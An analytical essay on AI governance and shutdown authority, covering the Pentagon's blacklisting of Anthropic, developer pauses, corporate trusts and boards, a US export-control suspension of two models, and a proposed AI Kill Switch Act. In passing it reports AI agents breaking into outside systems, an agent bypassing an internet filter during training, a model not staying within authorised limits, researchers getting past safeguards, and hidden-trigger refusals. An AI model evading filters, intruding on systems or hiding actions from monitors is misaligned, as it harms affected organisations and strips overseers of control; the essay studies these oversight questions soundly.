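Michael had set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo. He feared Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt someone had crossed one of its limits. He also wrote that the model could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party.

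Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded in a sworn declaration that Anthropic has no access to the model after handing it to the Pentagon or its main contractor. He said the delivered model is static, so it cannot drift, and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone installs it. Anthropic also told the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" after delivery, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*.

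The government's lawyers offered no evidence against this account in Lin's court. By the summer they had stopped arguing there that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

In theory, this promise should have been easy for the Pentagon to believe, because Anthropic had no switch to use. Schelling's house buyer also gains by giving up an option, but the bet that commits him works only if the seller knows about it. Michael seems not to have known how the delivery worked, and Anthropic did not see his memo until after it had sued. Lin thought the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had given it notice and a chance to respond.

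Anthropic also depends on the Pentagon because it has no off switch for the Claude model it delivered. If officers used the model for mass surveillance, Anthropic could not stop them and would probably not find out. The Pentagon holds the switch, so nobody at Anthropic could use it to protect Americans who object to being watched.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company. A month later, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel in Washington ruled against it, two to one.

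| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 27 August | 25 September |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority, Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes, as Lin reads it | No, as the majority reads it |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

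The law Lin had to interpret defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin understood this to mean covert acts. Anthropic had argued openly about its contract, and in her view a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

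She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She thought their conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, citing Michael's email about a deal and the government's talks with Anthropic, which began in April, about using its new Mythos model for sensitive work. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not be enough. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

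Anthropic had admitted, in Katsas's words, that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to keep the model from doing what Anthropic wants to prevent. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on what the company does, whatever its reasons.

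Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also worried that constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. This worry applies even without a remote switch. If a model's training makes it refuse a task in the middle of an operation, the officer using it is in much the same position as if somebody had turned it off.

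The Washington law covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic objects that a law aimed at hostile foreign actors now presumptively covers every government contractor. The objection has some force, because anyone who designs a product arranges how it works. If the definition is that wide, suppliers must rely mainly on the judgement of the officials who apply it for protection.

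According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Henderson argued in her dissent that Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk. That was the majority's view, so the summary probably omits the word "not".

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Washington majority said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because § 4713, unlike the law in her case, does not require a bad motive. The courts do disagree about retaliation, and the Washington judges were also more reluctant to interfere from the start. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed limited financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI during an active conflict.

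After both rulings, the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies could still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

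### The next version

In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) directed the parties to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before as well as after delivery. Anthropic can affect them before delivery because it trains them.

By the summer this had become the government's main technical argument. Its lawyers told Lin that Anthropic could secretly build its moral and policy judgements into a future model, whatever the contract allowed. At a July hearing, they added that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*).

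Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use the model for, and decides when to install it. The government had given her no evidence that such tests would miss a planted flaw. She also noted that many other software suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, so the danger was hardly unique to Anthropic. Katsas and Rao were less reassured by testing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

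Testing with realistic prompts should reveal a refusal that happens in ordinary use, but it is unlikely to catch one that a developer has hidden behind a rare trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 set off the refusal, 10,000 random tests would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. This is a reason to be careful with any supplier. It does not show that Anthropic would hide a refusal this way, and Lin found nothing to suggest that it had tried.

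A customer can refuse the new version and keep the old one, whose behaviour it knows. This protects the customer from a sabotaged update but also leaves it without repairs, like the hospitals whose installed copy keeps leaving out allergies until somebody loads the correction. Besides access, a guarantee about future versions would therefore need to give the customer a right to keep using the old version, enough time to test each replacement, and some account from the developer of what it had changed.

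Limits that the developer builds into the weights are also the only ones that still apply after delivery. Somebody worried about mass surveillance may want Claude to refuse to help with it on any computer, because no one at Anthropic can step in later. A general would see the same refusal as a fault that could get people killed. Thayer (2026) argues the military's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The developer could reduce that uncertainty by disclosing every built-in limit before delivery, so that the customer can plan around the limits or buy another model.

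### A promise to pause

The Pentagon feared that a developer would use the off switch wrongfully, but most other people worry more that a developer will fail to act. The relevant promises for that worry are those developers make about restraining themselves.

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of more capable models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

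As that title suggests, the company did not want to slow down while its rivals carried on. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because if a careful developer stops alone, its customers can move to a rival with weaker safeguards, and the pause may delay the dangerous capability by only a few months. The developer would then have lost its influence without protecting anyone for long.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The objection to the new condition is that a company with a long lead loses little by pausing, while a company with a rival close behind could lose a lot. In terms of the inequality, Anthropic kept its promise where *g* is small and withdrew it where *g* is large. Outsiders needed the promise most in a close race, because that is when a company is most tempted to compromise on safety. Anthropic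 would presumably also judge for itself how large its lead is.

Anthropic deserves credit for changing the policy openly, since withdrawing a promise does less harm than breaking it in secret. But the pledge held only as long as the company wanted to keep it, because no outside party had to agree to the change. By contrast, the English king could not alter the terms of his loans after 1688 without Parliament's consent.

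The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum. In the same week, Anthropic loosened one promise because of competition and kept two others, which limited military use, under heavy pressure from its government. Keeping those limits was expensive. The company estimated that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about working together. Its firmness is therefore decent evidence of how it would act on military use, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model if a rival were a month behind.

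One remedy is to bind every competitor to the same rules. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Amodei has called for regulation of all US frontier AI companies. If rivals had to pause under the same conditions, a developer would lose fewer customers by pausing, and *g* would fall even if the company's character did not change.

### Pauses that developers did carry out

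Developers do sometimes pause training. After OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for deployment. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

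OpenAI halted work again in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company ended that run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

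At the end of the month Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety before sales, though some are stronger evidence than others. The August pause came after the victim of an intrusion had made it public, when regulators and customers were watching and the company had a lot to lose by carrying on. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of willingness because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a planned release, even though outsiders might never have learned of the problem.

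Outsiders could see in October whether GPT-6.1 Astra was on sale, but not whether OpenAI was still using it internally, or whether the servers that had been training its best models were idle or doing something similar. The reason for the September pause was also hard to establish. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, linked it to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to incidents over the summer.

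A pause would be easier to believe if the developer first defined what it was stopping and then let others inspect the records of its computing use. A list of named models and training runs, with the date each one stopped, would be clearer than "our most capable models", which leaves room for argument about which models count. The developer also needs to define the condition for restarting, since a promise to pause until it feels confident commits it to very little.

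### Telling the people affected

Beneficiaries also depend on the developer to tell them when something has gone wrong, and the news can arrive late. Australia learned only after a delay that the online portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, had been accessed. Until a government learns of such access, it cannot check its logs, close the route in or warn patients whose records may be exposed.

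A developer may delay because it has not noticed the problem. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations by its models during misconfigured tests, some of them dating back to April. Better monitoring would shorten that kind of delay, but not one that begins after staff know about the problem, while lawyers and managers decide what to say.

A company can have honest reasons to wait before announcing an incident or a weakness publicly. The first account of an incident is often wrong, and publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it can help attackers. Neither reason justifies withholding the information from the affected organisation, because the developer can tell it privately and correct the details later.

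A fixed deadline would suit disclosure well. A developer could promise to notify an outside organisation within 24 hours of confirming that one of its models had entered that organisation's systems. To check whether the developer met the deadline, the organisation could compare the time of the notice with the developer's records. It would need someone with access to those records, or a court order for their release, because a developer that conceals an incident can also conceal when it learned of it.

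### How much to leave with the developer

The case for developers holding the controls is strongest when a response is needed within seconds or minutes. During an attack through a hosted model, the engineers who run it can cut off the attacker before a regulator could contact the right person. They can also choose a narrow response, because they know which filter or account to change. After the government's order in June, for example, Anthropic had to supply a new filter to bring its two models back. Anyone else given the controls would understand the model less well and would still have to ask the developer for help.

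The case against trusting developers with the off switch is that they have commercial reasons not to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, when news of a shutdown could cost them a great deal. Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon only hours after the government punished Anthropic for keeping its two limits. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its terms, but other developers could see how quickly a customer can replace a supplier that says no.

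These arguments apply to different tasks. The developer is usually the right party to carry out a stop on a hosted model, and it has to be closely involved in detecting faults and restoring service. It is a poor choice for verifying its own compliance, because outsiders would have only its word. Whether it should decide on a stop depends on how much it would lose. A developer can sensibly block a criminal's account on its own authority, since it loses only one customer. When a stop would mean losing a major release or its lead over a rival, someone who does not share in the profits should be able to order the stop over its managers' objections.

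For an isolated copy, the stop falls to the customer, and the contract should name before delivery who can order it.

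## Trusts, foundations and boards placed over developers

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body above their managers that is meant to put the company's mission before its sales. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and a charity chooses all of OpenAI's. This is meant to reduce *g* in the inequality, the gain from ignoring a warning, by giving final authority to people who would not share in that gain.

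Both companies are *public benefit corporations*. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. But experts in the same article say that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, so a lot depends on who the directors are and who can remove them.

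The power to choose directors works slowly, because the new directors still have to vote and managers still have to carry out the decision. A right to halt a release is quicker but covers only one kind of decision. Neither power helps much unless its holders learn of a danger in time.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

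| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters only | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

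Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's right to elect directors grew in stages as time passed and the company raised more money. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can now elect four of the seven directors and that the founders effectively control the other three seats. Public shareholders cannot outvote either group.

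Under Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says they also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A Wall Street Journal article translated in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but it would probably have to do so through its directors. To halt a release that Amodei wanted, the trustees would need to persuade their four directors to vote against him, or replace them with people who would. The board might then have to dismiss him if he refused to comply.

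The trust has not always kept its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the directors as of 7 October. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. If the board had split three to three, the chief executive would have had the deciding vote. The trustees could therefore have lost a vote on safety during those five months or so because they had left a seat unfilled.

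Now that the company has listed, the trust may also need the founders' cooperation to fill the fourth seat, which gives it a majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says the trust chooses three directors outright but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the seventh director, who may break ties. It also says the founders are expected to control that committee. This summary deserves caution because HeadTopics compiled it partly by machine from an Associated Press story. However, it is consistent with the filing's statement that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee.

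### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees. Existing trustees now elect new ones for one-year terms, and Anthropic says they consult the company when they do. No trustee may have a financial stake in Anthropic.

The filing describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published before the listing, raised the concern that the trust was losing its AI safety expertise. Two of the original five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, knew AI safety well, and both left without immediate replacements. Later appointees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, announced in 2026, and astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, who joined in October (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files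 Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

That may be less of a weakness than it sounds, because a former central banker knows what it is like to hold an independent office that politicians want to influence, and trustees can hire people to explain test results. But the directors they choose would have to judge a technical warning within days. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Unless they have their own technical staff, they will depend on the managers whose decision they are reviewing.

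### Ending the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of its stockholders could change the Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders therefore could not tell how easily investors might override the trustees. It did note one reassuring detail: Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and so could not contribute to a supermajority.

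According to NPR, ending the trust requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' own 50.1% counts towards that majority, the shareholder vote might add little to the founders' approval. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which suggests that the employees' votes count separately. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described the same alliance to NPR, in a dispute over whether to delay a model for a few months of extra tests.

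A single founder can therefore save the trust by refusing to end it. That seems safer than the arrangement Fortune (2026) described in June, under which a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The protection is weakest when a delay threatens the share price, because each of the seven founders holds stock worth more than $20 billion and they would all lose money together. Some way of ending the trust is still necessary, because somebody would have to be able to remove trustees who began blocking releases to help a rival or please a government.

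The founders' control can also end. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without paying for them. After that, the directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, so the trust may have the most power after its creators have left.

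In early October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, according to loops. The filing has since described the main powers, but the full texts still matter because the voting agreement could require the trustees to appoint particular people.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had more legal power over the company than Anthropic's trustees have now. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors had no vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

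Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees had also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Within five days, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

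The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. If they had held out, nearly all the staff would have left to build similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit would oversee them, and the board's control of the company would have lost most of its value.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people sometimes assume. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The directors also explained very little to the staff. Employees might well accept a two-month delay to one model if the board showed them alarming test results, and a delay would hurt them less than losing a popular chief executive.

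Anthropic's staff have more money at stake than OpenAI's had. NPR estimates that its 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each, although some surely hold far less. If a delayed release cut the share price by 10%, they would lose about $23 billion. Many of them joined because they worry about AI and might side with the trustees anyway. But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders cannot sell for up to a year. Until then, they have no easy way to avoid the loss if the price falls.

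### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025 but remained under nonprofit control. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation can appoint all of the corporation's directors and remove them at any time. It also received about 26% of OpenAI Group's shares, then worth roughly $130 billion.

Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states, supervise charities. To restructure, OpenAI therefore had to satisfy Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based. Jennings issued a statement saying that she did not object and listing the commitments she had relied on. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

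The undertakings go further than the ordinary law of public benefit corporations by requiring OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of significant governance changes. Bonta obtained a promise that the company would stay in California.

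The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend its meetings and receive its safety information. His committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees because it can stop a model without first replacing anyone. For example, if OpenAI were about to release an update that left patients' allergies out of discharge letters, the committee could delay it until the company fixed the fault.

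The committee's power to halt releases comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI was running a test when the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the harm did not depend on a release. The committee also oversees the company's safety practices and could have required better isolation beforehand, but only if it knew how the company runs its tests. A clearer rule would let the committee halt training and internal use on the same terms as a release.

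The two boards also overlap heavily. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. If the Foundation had tried to replace the company's directors for ignoring a danger, most of its own board would have been voting on their own removal. Jennings's terms gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, do not serve on the company's board. Two independent directors can ask difficult questions and record their dissent, but they cannot outvote the rest of the board.

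### Independence and its limits

The table applies the five tests to both bodies.

| Test | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can replace directors, but cannot itself halt a release | Its committee can halt a release, and its board can replace the company's directors |
| Incentive | Trustees hold no shares | The Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the company's value |
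| Visibility | The trust makes no public filings, though the listed company must report changes of director | The committee's proceedings are confidential |
| Replaceability | Trustees choose their successors, and founders and stockholders can end the trust | Directors choose their successors, and an attorney general can take them to court |
| Remedy | Some shareholders can sue, but patients cannot sue over the public purpose | An attorney general can enforce the charitable purpose, without necessarily compensating patients |

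Owning no shares removes a trustee's financial reason to ignore a warning but doesn't supply a reason to act on it. A trustee who stays silent loses little or no salary, and probably no reputation, because outsiders may never learn of the warning, while one who forces a stop will immediately face angry founders, employees and investors. In the inequality, *g* is small, but so are *L* and *F*, so even a mild wish to avoid conflict may be enough to keep a trustee silent. A trust could strengthen the incentive to act by publishing, a few months after each major release, what its members had seen and how they had voted.

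The OpenAI Foundation has a financial reason not to halt a release, because it pays for its charitable work from its stake in the company. If a halt cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion at the 2025 valuation. Its directors would not personally receive that money, but they might persuade themselves that the hospitals and research it could fund outweigh a modest risk from one model.

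Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure on any board that oversees it. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Its cash would cover a pause of some months, but a director who voted for a longer one would have to explain how the company would pay for computers it wasn't using.

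Outsiders can learn little about what Kolter's committee does. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release or demanded changes, citing confidentiality. OpenAI shelved a model the following September, but outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether the committee would have overruled managers who wanted to release it.

### Facts from the company

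Defenders can fairly say that these bodies are closer to the company than any regulator is. Their members take the job because they care about its mission, and they can see documents that customers and journalists never will. Anthropic, for example, has to notify the trust before it transfers the weights of a sufficiently capable model, which gives the trustees a chance to object. Before it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, the company also promised to share its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards with the trustees before release.

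However, all of this information comes from the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Managers may have thought the launch too minor to mention, but when they decide what to report, they also decide what the board can act on. Trustees would be better informed if safety staff could write to them directly and if the trustees had money to pay for their own tests.

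### What an attorney general adds

Patients harmed by a model cannot sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, because under Delaware law the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to members of the public on account of that purpose. Enforcement of the trust agreement relies on the company and on groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, neither of which includes the people the trust exists to protect.

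The listing has made it easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. In an unlisted company, the shareholders suing must together own 2% of the stock, which for Anthropic would be about $22 billion at the offer price. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a nurses' pension fund might be able to sue, though the nurses' patients could not. The fund would probably lose, because courts uphold a balancing decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Other shareholders could use the same law to complain that the board had been too cautious.

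An attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose without owning shares or having suffered harm, which largely answers the objection that nobody outside can sue. Because OpenAI must tell her of major changes in advance, it is also harder for investors to rewrite the arrangement quietly. She can reduce the dependence on the company for facts by demanding documents, but only once she has some reason to ask. None of these powers would stop 700 employees from leaving. She is also an elected politician with many other duties, and could neglect a warning or pursue a company because doing so was popular.

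Anthropic was never a charity and has made no comparable commitments to any attorney general. Its founders and stockholders would not need a public official's approval to end its trust. OpenAI is therefore under a stronger outside check, even though Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial ties to the company they oversee.

OpenAI could sell shares to the public as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and this may test its undertakings. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

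## Governments with the power to order a shutdown

While an attorney general may need years to enforce a charity's purpose in court, a national government can sometimes stop a model the same evening it issues an order. The US government did so on 12 June 2026, with the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Officials issued that order under export laws. Legislators have since drafted rules specifically for AI that would set out when a government may stop a model and how the developer can object.

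### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department used *export controls*, which require a company to get a licence before it supplies certain technology to foreigners. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic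 could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the national security concern, and officials had described their evidence only orally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to find software flaws. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic investigated, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code.

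On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos. Some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could then use Mythos again, but Fable stayed offline. Meanwhile Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which the company says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

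The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the testers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though the company had an interest in reporting that result. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models became available again the next day.

### Fast, broad and hard to check

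The government stopped the models three days after their release, based on a single report. It had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, when an objection would have disrupted nobody, although the Amazon report may not have existed then.

But the order was poorly suited to the danger. The letter restricted only foreigners, yet if the bypass made Fable a useful weapon, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one.

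It is harder to say whether this was wrongful use, because nobody had agreed in advance on the conditions for stopping a model. Anthropic says the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from models that stayed on sale. But Anthropic lost sales because of the order, so it has an interest in saying this, and outsiders cannot compare its account with the government's reasons, which were not in the letter. Anthropic had a better filter within three weeks, which the government's defenders could cite as evidence that the pressure worked. But an order to block the reported method by a fixed date would probably have produced the same filter with far less disruption.

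The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions, the first from 2009, in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote access to software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to every foreigner. By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

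Users outside the United States had the least say. For example, a hospital in Toronto that used Fable to draft discharge letters would have lost the model on a Friday evening without notice, and its patients cannot vote in American elections. The hospital might have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect, but only if its software allowed it.

American organisations were also the first to get Mythos back. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. That is a reasonable aim for an American official, but it offers little to people in other countries, such as a patient in Toronto.

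Governments can also limit a model without giving an order. On the day of the partial easing, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. It called this a short-term step. A request may do less damage than a shutdown, but it is harder to challenge because a court has no decision to review.

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

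### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to turn off a model. The developer's engineers would carry out the order, and the government could not turn off the model directly. This avoids building a government control that an attacker could take over, but it makes every shutdown depend on the developer's cooperation.

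The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new developer could release a very capable model and remain exempt for its first year. A company that only publishes weights for download might also be exempt. The department could close these gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

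Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an older version. An older version would be best for the twelve hospitals in the earlier example, because they could keep using the software and it would still list patients' allergies.

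The secretary could give an order only after a *covered incident*, which means one of four things:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
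- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

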